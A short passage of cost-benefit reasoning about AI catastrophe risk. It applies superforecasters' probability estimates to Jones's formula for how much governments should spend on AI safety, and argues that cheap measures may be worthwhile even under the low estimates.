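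The conclusion that the superforecasters' estimates justify no spending isn't secure, though. Jones's calculation uses a person's own chance of dying, which includes death in disasters that fall short of extinction. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.73% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. If the catastrophes short of extinction kill 20% of humanity on average, counting them raises the risk of death from 0.03% to 0.17%, just under the break-even point. If they kill 30%, the risk is 0.24%, and some spending becomes worthwhile. The forecasts also presumably account for safety work that people will do anyway, while Jones's formula uses the risk without any safety work, which would be higher.

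On the extinction figures alone, a measure that reduces the risk about 6.7 times as much per dollar as Jones assumes (0.20 / 0.03) is worth its cost even if the superforecasters are right. A government that can't tell which group to believe could fund such measures first. It would have to choose between the two estimates only when considering a programme that costs several per cent of GDP.
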